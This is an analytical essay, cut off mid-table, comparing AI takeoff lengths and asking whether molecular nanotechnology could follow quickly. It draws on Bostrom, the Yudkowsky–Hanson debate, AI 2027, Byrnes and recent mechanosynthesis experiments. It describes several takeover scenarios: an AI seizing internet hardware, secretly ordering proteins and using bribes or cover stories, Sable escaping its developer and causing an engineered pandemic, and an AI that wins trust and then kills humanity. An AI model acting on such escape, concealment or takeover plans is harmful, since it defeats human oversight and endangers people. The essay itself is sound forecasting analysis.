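# AI takeoff in hours or in months: what the difference means for nanotechnology and for scenarios like AI 2027

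## What it means for a takeoff to last hours or months

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI that can do roughly any cognitive work a human expert can, such as writing software, designing an experiment or planning a campaign. ASI is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Some writers expect the transition to take hours or weeks, others many months, and others years or decades. The length matters because it limits how many problems people could notice and fix along the way.

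*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to AI 2027, the best-known recent takeoff scenario, gives "much better" a fairly exact meaning. A superintelligence must be twice as far above the best professional in a field as that professional is above the median one, and this must hold for every cognitive task. The term AGI is looser. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, says it has largely abandoned the term because people define it differently. It uses narrower milestones instead, such as the "automated coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of an AI company.

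The idea that AI might speed up its own development goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and that machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later notion of a technological singularity to his paper. His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, because it is equally sound whether each round of redesign takes an afternoon or ten years.

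### Bostrom's three ranges

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days; a moderate one, months or years; a slow one, decades or centuries. People can adapt and respond over decades, but over hours they have only the preparations they made beforehand. Bostrom warns that in a fast takeoff, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." His ranges leave out weeks, although the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has spoken of weeks or hours.

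AI 2027 describes a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's measure. The AI Futures Project published this detailed story in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that automates first programming and then the rest of AI research. The company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superintelligence nine months later, in December. Many people call that fast, including the AI Futures Project, which uses "fast takeoff" for any passage from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. *Takeoff*, an introductory textbook chapter from CeSIA, reserves "fast" for hours or days and calls months or years "slow". Two people who agree that a takeoff will be "fast" may therefore expect quite different things, so it is safer to say how many hours or months they expect it to last.

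What would put a takeoff in one range and not another? Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, sets out his answer in *Superintelligence 6*. It is an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human researchers. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI itself begins to supply most of it, and from then on each improvement to the AI increases the effort going into the next one. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Bostrom expected effort to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall, so he concluded that a fast or moderate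 takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

The equation is consistent with a takeoff of either hours or months. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is ten doublings above human level. The takeoff lasts ten hours if each doubling takes an hour, and ten months if each takes a month. The dispute is about how long a doubling takes, which depends on how long experiments run, how much computing power they need, and how quickly good ideas run out.

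Grace did not find Bostrom's argument convincing, and thought its weakest step was the one that takes an AI project up to the crossover. She gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. Its own staff would benefit, since they search the web too. But if searching takes up 0.5% of their working hours, the saving is 0.05%, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to cause an explosion. A project has to supply a large share of its own inputs before self-improvement makes much difference. AI that writes most of a laboratory's code is much closer to that condition than a search engine is, but the example shows that we can conclude little from the fact that AI helps to build AI without knowing how much it helps.

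### Where the count begins and ends

Even when people agree on the sequence of events, the length of a takeoff depends on when they start counting. This is easy to see in AI 2027, because Kokotajlo and Lifland date each milestone. A superhuman coder does the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole job of research, including choosing which experiments to run. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human at that job, but not necessarily at everything else.

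| Start of the count | Date in AI 2027 | Time until superintelligence (December 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 9 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 1 month |

AGI does not appear in the table, and it is hard to place. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, tentatively placed Agent-4, OpenBrain's leading system in late 2027, somewhere between AGI and superintelligence in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026). On that reading, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes a few months at most, and a reader who assumes that the "nine months" began at AGI will think the takeoff is slower than the scenario describes.

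Other forecasters measure a different interval. AI Futures Project describes an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson that covers the time from when AI can do 20% of tasks to when it can do 100%. If those are the cognitive tasks of the whole economy, this interval ends at about the point where AGI begins, so it doesn't overlap with the interval from AGI to superintelligence. Someone could consistently expect the first to take five years and the second five weeks, which would be a slow takeoff by one measure and a fast takeoff by the other.

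The nine months are also only one outcome in a very wide forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated when superintelligence would arrive if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. Their median was April 2028, about four months later than in the story, and their 80% interval ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. By 2026, Lifland's own median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, and his 80th percentile was about ten years.

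### Capability and impact

"Takeoff" can also be confusing because it may refer to capability, meaning what the best AI could do if somebody put it to work, or to impact, meaning what has changed in the world because somebody used it. CeSIA's definition of takeoff speed covers both how quickly AI systems become dramatically more powerful and how quickly they cause major changes in society. Davidson's percentages concern capability, while Paul Christiano, a researcher who expects a takeoff over years, defines its speed by the growth of world economic output, which measures impact.

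AI's impact often lags behind its capabilities. An AI might be able to do all the administrative work of a hospital on the day its developer finishes training it. The hospital may still run as before for years, because it has contracts to honour and regulators to satisfy, because the staff object, and because managers are wary of handing patient records to a machine they do not understand. If the same happened across the economy, AI could reach human level in most fields while economic statistics hardly changed.

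Impact can also arrive more suddenly than capability grew. An AI company might keep its best systems for its own research and sell little to outsiders until it has something far better. The public would then see several generations of progress at once. And if an AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers could act without their permission, it would not have to wait for customers to adopt it. Its impact could jump on the day it acted, after months of unseen growth in its capability.

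### Takeoff length and build-out time

A superintelligence that exists only as software on a company's servers has designs, plans and arguments. To have factories, robots or weapons, someone or something must make them. The calendar time a superintelligence needs to turn designs into working physical technology is the build-out time, and it is separate from the takeoff length. In AI 2027, in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing against its Chinese rival, the two follow one another like this:

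| Period | What happens | Duration it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| March to December 2027 | AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence | Takeoff length: nine months |
| 2028 and 2029 | Robots and factories multiply under AI direction | Build-out time: about two years |
| 2030 | AI kills most or all humans and carries on without them | |

Filan asked why an AI so far beyond human ability should need two years. Lifland answered that the authors did not feel strongly about the number. He said an AI already in control would lose little by waiting and would want to be sure it could survive without human labour. The two years are weak evidence about how fast a superintelligence could build things, because the AI in the story is in no hurry.

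Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, at the end of the takeoff and before the build-out has properly begun. By then the company trusts the AI, the government is coming to trust it, and the people who might stop it are taking its advice. Filan remarked that 2028 and 2029 seem "basically fine for humans in many ways". In this story, anyone who waited for visible physical danger before acting would be about two years too late.

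The same distinction applies to molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules under precise control. Such machines would be powerful because they could copy themselves, and forty doublings turn one machine into about a trillion. Whether anyone could build them is in dispute. If they are possible, a superintelligence could develop them after the takeoff. Nanotechnology could therefore still determine what happened next even if *AI 2027* were right about its nine-month takeoff and no nanotechnology appeared during it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. A technology that looked thirty years away when the takeoff ended might then arrive within years or months.

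The time people have before nanotechnology works is what matters to them, and a short takeoff does not always reduce it. Suppose that in one world AI becomes superintelligent in two days and then needs two years to develop nanotechnology, while in another the takeoff lasts nine months and nanotechnology follows within a month. People in the first world have about 24 months before the technology exists, and people in the second have about ten. (This assumes that work on nanotechnology starts only when the takeoff ends. It could start earlier if weaker systems can do part of it.) But during a takeoff, people may still be able to test, understand and switch off the systems they are dealing with. Afterwards they would face a system that plans better than they do, so two years after a takeoff could be less useful to them than nine months during one.

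Nanotechnology attracts attention because it might confer what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals and opposition. A superintelligence might also gain that advantage through engineered disease, armies of robots or political influence, so a proof that nanotechnology is impossible would not remove the danger. Takeoff length also determines how much a head start matters. Two months would matter little in a takeoff lasting decades, but Lifland observed that it is a very wide gap between competitors during a fast one. A rival two months behind OpenBrain in December 2027 would have the systems OpenBrain had in October, before it had built even a superintelligent AI researcher.

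Describing a takeoff, whether it lasts hours or years, therefore requires answering the same questions. How long does the takeoff last, from which starting point to which end point, and what determines that? What must the AI then build before it can overpower anyone, and how long will that take? At each stage, who can notice what is happening and still do something about it?

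## A takeoff in hours to weeks: Yudkowsky's mail-order protein scenario

The best-known argument for a takeoff in hours or weeks comes from a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They debated in late 2008 on a blog they shared, and again in person in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

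Yudkowsky thought that at some point an AI's abilities would jump within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", leaving it far smarter than anything else around. He called this "FOOM", after the sound of an explosion. The AI could then quickly make technological advances that would take people decades, probably including full molecular nanotechnology. He also expected the jump to be local, happening to one AI in one project while the rest of the world carried on as before. In 2011 he described this with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement".

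Yudkowsky counts his weeks or hours from the critical point, where an AI can improve itself enough to keep going without its programmers. He allowed "some number of years" for the programmers to bring it there. The AI might reach that point well before it matches them. In the case that worried him most, it starts out less intelligent than the researchers but much faster, and then passes the level of a very smart human. Bostrom starts counting at human level, so Yudkowsky's few weeks may have to include a larger gain in ability than Bostrom's.

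### Why it might take only hours

The main reason he gave is recursive self-improvement. Suppose an AI's programmers ask it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving its own memories. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself, and it will then be a little better at the next problem of this kind. People have never been able to do this. Science has improved our knowledge and our methods, but our brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years.

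Yudkowsky compared the difference to a bond. If you spend the interest every year, your total return grows in a straight line:

y = mt

If you use the interest to buy more bonds, the return depends on how much you already have:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)

He did not think such a simple equation could describe a self-improving AI. He meant the equation to show that past progress is a poor guide to future progress, because the future contains a new feedback loop.

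The feedback could also die out. In a nuclear pile, the reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to slightly more than one other, and dies away if the average is slightly below one. Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement would behave the same way. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) can optimise itself, but this makes it faster only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that could rewrite some of its own rules, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI would either stall or improve explosively fast. A steady rise at a pace comfortable for humans would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered very unlikely.

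This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the bond equation, like Bostrom's, fits a takeoff of any length. Yudkowsky said that he did not believe anyone could calculate the course of a takeoff. He argued instead that a takeoff is unlikely to happen on a human timescale, because human timescales cover a narrow range. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week and somewhat under 10^19 in a century, a difference of only about five thousand times. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will improve at a human pace, but it accounts only for time spent on computation. If each improvement has to wait for a month-long experiment, the speed of the processor makes little difference.

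The second reason is spare hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its next set of changes would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers on the internet, or earns money to rent more machines. Even if ten thousand times the hardware made it improve only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement would run on all the new machines too. He wrote that our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold over five million years, while a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

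Spare hardware matters less if the first AI that can improve itself already needs most of the computers its developer can get. It would have to find thousands of times more elsewhere, and that much may not be available. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human one. He called this a rough guess with no real numbers behind it, but the case for a takeoff in hours depends heavily on it.

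He also argued that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. A human brain is only about three times as large as we would expect in a primate of our size, yet people build things that no chimpanzee could. Evolution got from apes to humans without planning, and with no sign that further gains were becoming harder to find. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the gains to stop with us, since human thinking has obvious flaws. Scientists follow false leads and cling to bad theories, and he guessed that fixing such faults alone would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. The difference between an average person and Einstein is small compared with the range above us, and a quickly improving AI might cross it before anyone noticed.

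The flaws did not persuade Hanson. He said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. His objection is fair. The flaws suggest that greater intelligence than ours is possible, and the chimpanzee comparison suggests that small changes to a brain can matter a great deal, but we can't infer from either how long it takes to find the right changes.

### From a parcel of proteins to nanotechnology

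A superintelligence in a basement would still have no factory. Yudkowsky's suggestion was that it could order its first tools by post.

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI works out how to predict the folding, so it can design proteins for particular jobs. It emails the matching DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and the company ships the proteins. They assemble themselves into a simple machine, which builds a better machine, which builds an even better one. A few days later, the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

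One part of this scenario has come true without superintelligence. In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins. No nanotechnology followed. Predicting how a protein folds falls far short of designing proteins that fit together into a working factory, which the scenario requires.

Proteins already build things, so the idea that they could is not far-fetched. Every living cell contains ribosomes, tiny structures that make proteins by following genetic instructions. Yudkowsky pointed out that ribosomes are fairly general factories and can make copies of themselves. But chemists and engineers dispute whether the same route could lead to machines that place atoms wherever a designer wants them.

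Even in this version, the physical work takes days, because Yudkowsky assumed that the company would need 72 hours to fill an order. If an AI became superintelligent at noon on Monday, it would have its first proteins at noon on Thursday, and the proteins could start building things only after that. The nanotechnology would therefore come after an hours-long takeoff. The two could overlap only if the takeoff lasted for weeks and the AI started ordering early.

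The 72 hours are also serial time, meaning time taken by steps that must follow one another. The AI could order a thousand proteins at once, but it would have to wait for them to arrive before it could use the results to correct the next order. At three days each, ten successive orders take a month and forty take four months. So "a few days" assumes that the AI gets its designs right on the first or second attempt. Yudkowsky thought this plausible because he believed that a well-designed mind could learn far more than we do from the same data. If he was wrong, the AI might still become superintelligent in hours, but the nanotechnology would take months or longer.

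Yudkowsky's own writing on nanotechnology gives some grounds for doubt. *Nanosystems*, by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, makes the classic technical case for the technology. Yudkowsky found its assumptions properly cautious, except about debugging, because Drexler assumed that a faulty part would fail at once, visibly and without side effects. Yudkowsky also noted that self-copying comes in degrees. A machine might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from outside. He cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days, but said their owner would still need to design weapons or surveillance systems in order to govern.

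For these reasons he could believe that *people* might develop nanotechnology gradually, with no country ever getting far ahead. A superintelligence could move much faster if the hard part is design, because it could do in hours the design work that takes engineers years. But it would have to run experiments like anyone else if the hard part is finding out how real molecules behave.

### Why nanotechnology carries so much of the argument

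Yudkowsky illustrated the importance of supply chains by imagining that someone sends a modern computer back to 1950. He guessed that whoever received it could not use it to take over the world, even if it went to the Soviet Union. The computer might be extremely useful, but nobody in 1950 could build a second one without an entire industry of chip factories. A nanofactory with a library of designs, however, could make more nanofactories and the solar cells to power them. Instead of relying on suppliers, it would use the atoms around it, which Yudkowsky described as an unlimited stock of perfectly machined spare parts.

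An AI without nanotechnology depends on people to run power stations, replace broken chips and drive lorries, so it would soon stop working if it killed them. It would have to wait until robots could do these jobs, or persuade people to keep doing them. With nanotechnology, it could do without people almost at once. The immediate danger from an AI that becomes superintelligent overnight is limited by what it can do without human help, and nanotechnology would let it do much more.

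The protein route would also be easy to hide. People would notice the mines, factories and great deal of electricity that an army of robots needs, but not a tube of protein. In the comments, Hanson wrote that an AI would find it harder to build what it needed undetected if manufacturing stayed spread out across the economy. Yudkowsky answered that it would not have to be invisible, since an AI with better social skills than ours could offer bribes or invent a cover story for almost anything, and one more order at a protein laboratory would not set off an alarm.

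Hanson thought it might take "more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world". When Yudkowsky brought up ribosomes, Hanson replied that he was only pointing out how much intelligence the story required. In that story, a week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

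I think the scenario is weakest here. Each step may be possible, but they must all succeed quickly and in secret, and the AI must manage them with hardly any practice in the physical world. Yudkowsky would answer that a superintelligence could find a better route than any he can think of. That may be so, but then we can't use the 72-hour figure to estimate how long the better route would take.

### Hanson's reply

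Hanson mainly objected to the idea that one small project could outpace everyone else. He argued that most progress comes from a very large number of small innovations by many people who buy, copy and improve on each other's work.

Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team built the first computer mouse and demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which is about as close as anyone has come to recursive self-improvement with computers. He also understood what computers would be good for long before most people did. Yet his team never got far ahead of everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial insight, but good tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from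 a large community of builders and users.

Hanson made the same point about cities. New York is valuable because of how its people and businesses fit together, but nobody expects a genius to discover the theory of cities, build a perfect one and take over the world with the profits. He believed that making a mind work, like making a city work, is mostly a matter of getting a lot of details right.

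Hanson also tried to quantify Yudkowsky's claim. He estimated that an AI that starts out less capable than one person and ends up stronger than the whole world must grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. To do that in a week, it would have to double about every three hours. Yudkowsky said that this did not sound right. He expected two to six orders of magnitude between the critical point and nanotechnology, with more growth afterwards. If those roughly seven to twenty doublings took a week, the AI would double every eight to twenty-five hours, which is still very fast. The correction also shows how much the scenario depends on nanotechnology, since most of the growth that Hanson was counting would come after the AI had it.

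Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view as a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention helps people make the next and there is no single moment when it all happens. He still expected rapid change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which he expects a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years, as it does now. He thought much of the world would share in this growth. He also accepted that Yudkowsky had a small chance of being right, and was glad somebody was working on it.

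### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but he argued that an AI that could do all its own research would not have the same problem. Engelbart's tools did not improve his team's brains, and nearly all the progress he relied on came from outside, so the feedback was as weak as in Grace's search-engine example.

He also did not think that AI projects would share their progress the way companies in an economy do. AIs with different designs store knowledge in different forms, so one cannot simply plug in what another has learned. At the time, most projects wrote their own code and borrowed little from their rivals. He compared them to species, whose members share genes with each other but not with other species. An improvement that one AI made to itself, and everything that followed from it, would therefore stay with that AI.

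Later developments have counted against parts of both pictures. A single large language model can write programs, translate and answer questions about medicine, whereas Hanson, in Yudkowsky's summary, expected many specialised AIs that would match a human only when taken together. The leading systems also come from companies, not from a basement. These companies spend enormous sums on computers, use many of the same published methods and sell their models to millions of customers. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that the AI of the 2010s scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he defended against Hanson. He takes this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than he expected. It is also evidence that AI can become very capable and very visible before any intelligence explosion begins.

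Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. That may be true of a small team in a basement, but secrecy would be much harder for a company whose data centres use as much electricity as a city.

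### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Few AI safety researchers now expect a takeoff like the one Yudkowsky described in 2008. Steven Byrnes still does, and he defended the idea in his essay "Foom and Doom" (2025). He guesses that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance see large language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thinks they are wrong, and that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does.

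If so, the steady progress of today's models is weak evidence of how fast the takeoff will be. Researchers might work on the new kind of AI for years without impressive results because it lacked something essential. Once they found the missing piece, it could improve very quickly. Byrnes also expects it to need far less computing power than today's models. A small team could then afford to build it, and existing data centres could run a great many copies. The 2008 argument about spare hardware would then apply more strongly, since there is now far more of it.

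In the extreme version, a small team with fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips (or the equivalent) takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI. One researcher who replied to Byrnes gave this about a 3% chance, and would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree with him. He expects a takeoff of six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, and thinks it could take a decade.

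His reasons do not depend much on language models reaching superintelligence. New technologies usually work badly before they work well, so he would expect even a brain-like AI to go through a visibly clumsy stage. He also thinks that computing power drives much of the progress in AI, which favours large companies over small teams. And he regards the huge investment in AI as evidence of about two to one against the basement picture, because he would expect heavy spending before a gradual takeoff but not before a sudden one. Evidence of that strength should lower somebody's confidence in the basement picture from 90% to about 82%, or from even odds to one in three. This shift is modest, and Byrnes can reasonably say that investment in language models is weak evidence about an AI that nobody has invented yet.

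The same researcher gives about a 10% chance that AI will make a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that such a jump will happen at some point before AI is far beyond humans. He can also imagine that extra computing power will start to add much more intelligence than it does now. In that case, AI might pass through the whole range of human ability in months, or perhaps weeks, but he doubts that it would take only days.

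Another respondent conceded more to Byrnes. He or she thought a new kind of AI would probably take off faster than language models, but that abilities such as long-term memory would be poor at first and improve gradually. If that is right, people would have some warning even if Byrnes is correct about where superintelligence will come from. The warning might be hard to recognise, though, because a clumsy early version of a brain-like AI could look much like any other disappointing research project.

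### Sable

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tell a slower story that takes far longer than a week. Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes from the company that trained it before becoming superintelligent. At first it still needs people, so it works through human helpers and computers outside the company's control. An engineered disease causes much of the damage.

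Sable has to rely on means that already exist or nearly exist, which makes its story easier to believe than the mail-order one but also gives people more chances to interfere. As long as Sable needs human helpers and other people's computers, a helper could go to the police, or somebody could notice and switch the computers off.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, still treats nanotechnology as a serious possibility. It argues that much of a smarter-than-human AI's power would come from inventing new technologies. It concedes that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess most of the next century's inventions, but notes that scientists have predicted many inventions decades or even centuries before anyone built them. Such predictions can show that a technology is possible, but they are much less reliable about how long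 it will take to build, and the mail-order scenario needs it to take days.

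## How long it would take to develop molecular nanotechnology

The nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario comes from Drexler, who introduced it to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built the machines described in either book, so an AI would have to finish the research before it could build them.

### Assemblers and nanofactories

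Chemists usually make a molecule by mixing its ingredients in a liquid or gas, where they collide at random. Drexler proposed holding a reactive molecule and moving it to a chosen spot, so that it could react only there. He called a device that does this an assembler, and the chemistry mechanosynthesis. Ribosomes also join molecules in a set order, but they make only proteins. An assembler would take its instructions from a computer and could work with much harder materials, such as diamond.

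It could also build another assembler. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. In ten hours the population would double 36 times, turning one machine into more than 68 billion. With unlimited raw material, the machines would outweigh the Earth in under two days, but the material would run out long before then. If this is even roughly right, nearly all the lead time would go into getting the first working assembler, since making a great many more would take only hours or days.

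Self-copying machines might run short of raw material sooner than Drexler's example suggests. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine that contained much of any rare element would face the same limit outside a factory.

By 2003 Drexler was describing something more like an ordinary factory. His nanofactory would sit on a desk and contain no free-roaming robots. Tiny devices would join molecules into small parts, and conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices, which would assemble them into products of everyday size, including more nanofactories. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop the idea, such a factory would run mainly on simple fuels like natural gas or propane and would need electricity and cooling. An AI that owned one would therefore depend on someone else's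 power supply until the factory had built it one of its own.

Drexler saw two ways to begin. One starts with proteins or other molecules that assemble themselves in water. Engineers would use them to build simple machines with a little control over where molecules go, then use those machines to build stiffer and more precise ones. In the other, engineers would build the first parts directly with a microscope that can move single atoms. The mail-order scenario follows the first route, while most laboratory work on mechanosynthesis has followed the second.

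### The argument with Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), thought that assemblers were physically impossible. He argued that an assembler would have to hold all the atoms around a reaction to control it, and that there is no room for so many manipulators. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atoms would stick to the manipulators and the assembler couldn't let go of them. *Chemical & Engineering News* published the letters that he and Drexler wrote to each other, with an introduction by Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

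Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. The atoms in a molecule already hold each other in place, so a machine only has to position the molecule. He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers, and that an assembler could too.

Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, which work in water and so cannot make anything that water would destroy. No living thing has ever made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler's tools were like enzymes, they could build little more than biology does. If they worked in a vacuum, Smalley asked what new chemistry they would use.

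The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took this as an admission that assemblers could work with enzyme-like tools. That reading is generous, because Smalley thought such tools would be too limited to matter. In his last letter, he argued that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want, just as pushing a boy and a girl together won't make them fall in love. He granted that a machine might control a few reactions reliably, but he expected "a very, very short list" of them.

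Drexler answered that an engineer can choose the reactions that work and avoid the others. He calculated that, for suitable reactions, a machine could carry out about a million steps a second, with errors as rare as those of a computer's switches. By this point, he and Smalley mostly disagreed about how long Smalley's list was. Only experiments could settle that, and hardly any had been done by 2003.

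The US National Research Council reached a similar position in 2006, in a review requested by Congress. Its committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, speed or error rates of the manufacturing Drexler proposed, but it did not call his proposals impossible. It recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experiments.

Drexler had also reminded Smalley of Smalley's own remark that when scientists call something possible, "they're probably underestimating how long it will take", but when they call it impossible, they are probably wrong. Drexler was relying on the point about impossibility, but the point about timing is more of a problem for anyone who expects nanotechnology within days of a takeoff.

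### Ten months with diamond

In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler, started the Nanofactory Collaboration to turn his ideas into a laboratory programme. The group planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, and then run many tools at once, all by 2023. Under the plan, nanofactories would be on sale by 2030.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, tells the story of this project. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's phrase for tiny self-copying machines made of something like diamond, and titotal wanted to know how close anyone had come to building them.

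The first difficulty is getting a tool to release its cargo. At the scale of atoms, a tool can't grip by friction. It has to bond chemically with the cargo, bond the cargo to the surface, and then break the first bond without breaking the second. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and ripping your hand away.

In one of the project's simulations, a tool with a germanium tip carried two carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The atoms bonded easily, but in four attempts out of five the tool took them away again when it withdrew. A similar tool with a silicon tip failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Two loaded tools would also stick together if they met, so anyone using many of them would have to keep them apart.

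Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader was Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's ideas in a 2004 debate. The team gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface was so hard to image that apparently only one group had ever managed it, and without an image the researchers could not tell whether they had placed anything. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, but never deposited an atom.

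A skilled human team took ten months, slightly longer than the whole takeoff in AI 2027, to find out that it had started with the wrong material. A superintelligence might have known this from the start, but the project's theorists were also competent, and they had spent years working on tools for a surface that experimenters could barely see.

titotal guessed that at the pace of 2023 molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it ever arrived. They expected AI to speed this up less than many people think. An AI learning the game of Go can play 100,000 games a minute, but an accurate simulation in quantum chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and after that somebody still has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. Robots could do much of this, but somebody would have to build the robots first, without any help from nanotechnology.

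Several readers objected that this missed the point, because titotal had mostly assumed that no intelligence explosion would happen. One said that waiting weeks or even months would not stop an AI that is patient and stays hidden. Others thought an AI could redesign living cells instead of using diamond.

Another reader found the change of mechanism suspicious. Someone who expects one mechanism to cause an outcome, and then learns that it won't, may still be right about the outcome but should be a little less sure of it, especially if that mechanism was their favourite example. This seems correct, and it should weaken forecasts of when an AI could act more than forecasts of whether it could, because the few days in Yudkowsky's scenario are specific to one mechanism.

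### Carbon on silicon

titotal called the research "fairly dead", and judging by the scientific journals it was. But at least one company had been working on it for years. CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa, applied for patents instead of publishing papers, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of its scientists. It released its first experimental paper in August 2025. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors of the three that followed.

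The company's method reverses the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The needle can push atoms around, but nobody knows the exact shape of its tip, which may change during the work. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes putting upright tool molecules on the sample and moving a flat piece of silicon over them. Each molecule produces an image of the silicon and can also react with it. The molecules stand far apart, which deals with titotal's worry about tools sticking together, at least while there are few of them.

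To add carbon, the researchers line up a chosen spot on the silicon with a molecule that carries two reactive carbon atoms. They turn off the voltage and bring the two together until a bond forms. If this works, the carbon stays on the silicon when they pull the two apart. They then move the silicon to a fresh molecule, which they use to see the result and can also use to make the next change.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X shape, and also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four atoms (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Blue, Morin and colleagues worked on bare silicon, where the same tool sometimes left its carbon behind and sometimes pulled out a silicon atom (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026). They then designed a tool that only removed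 silicon, and used it to take about ten atoms out of the surface in an L shape.

| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
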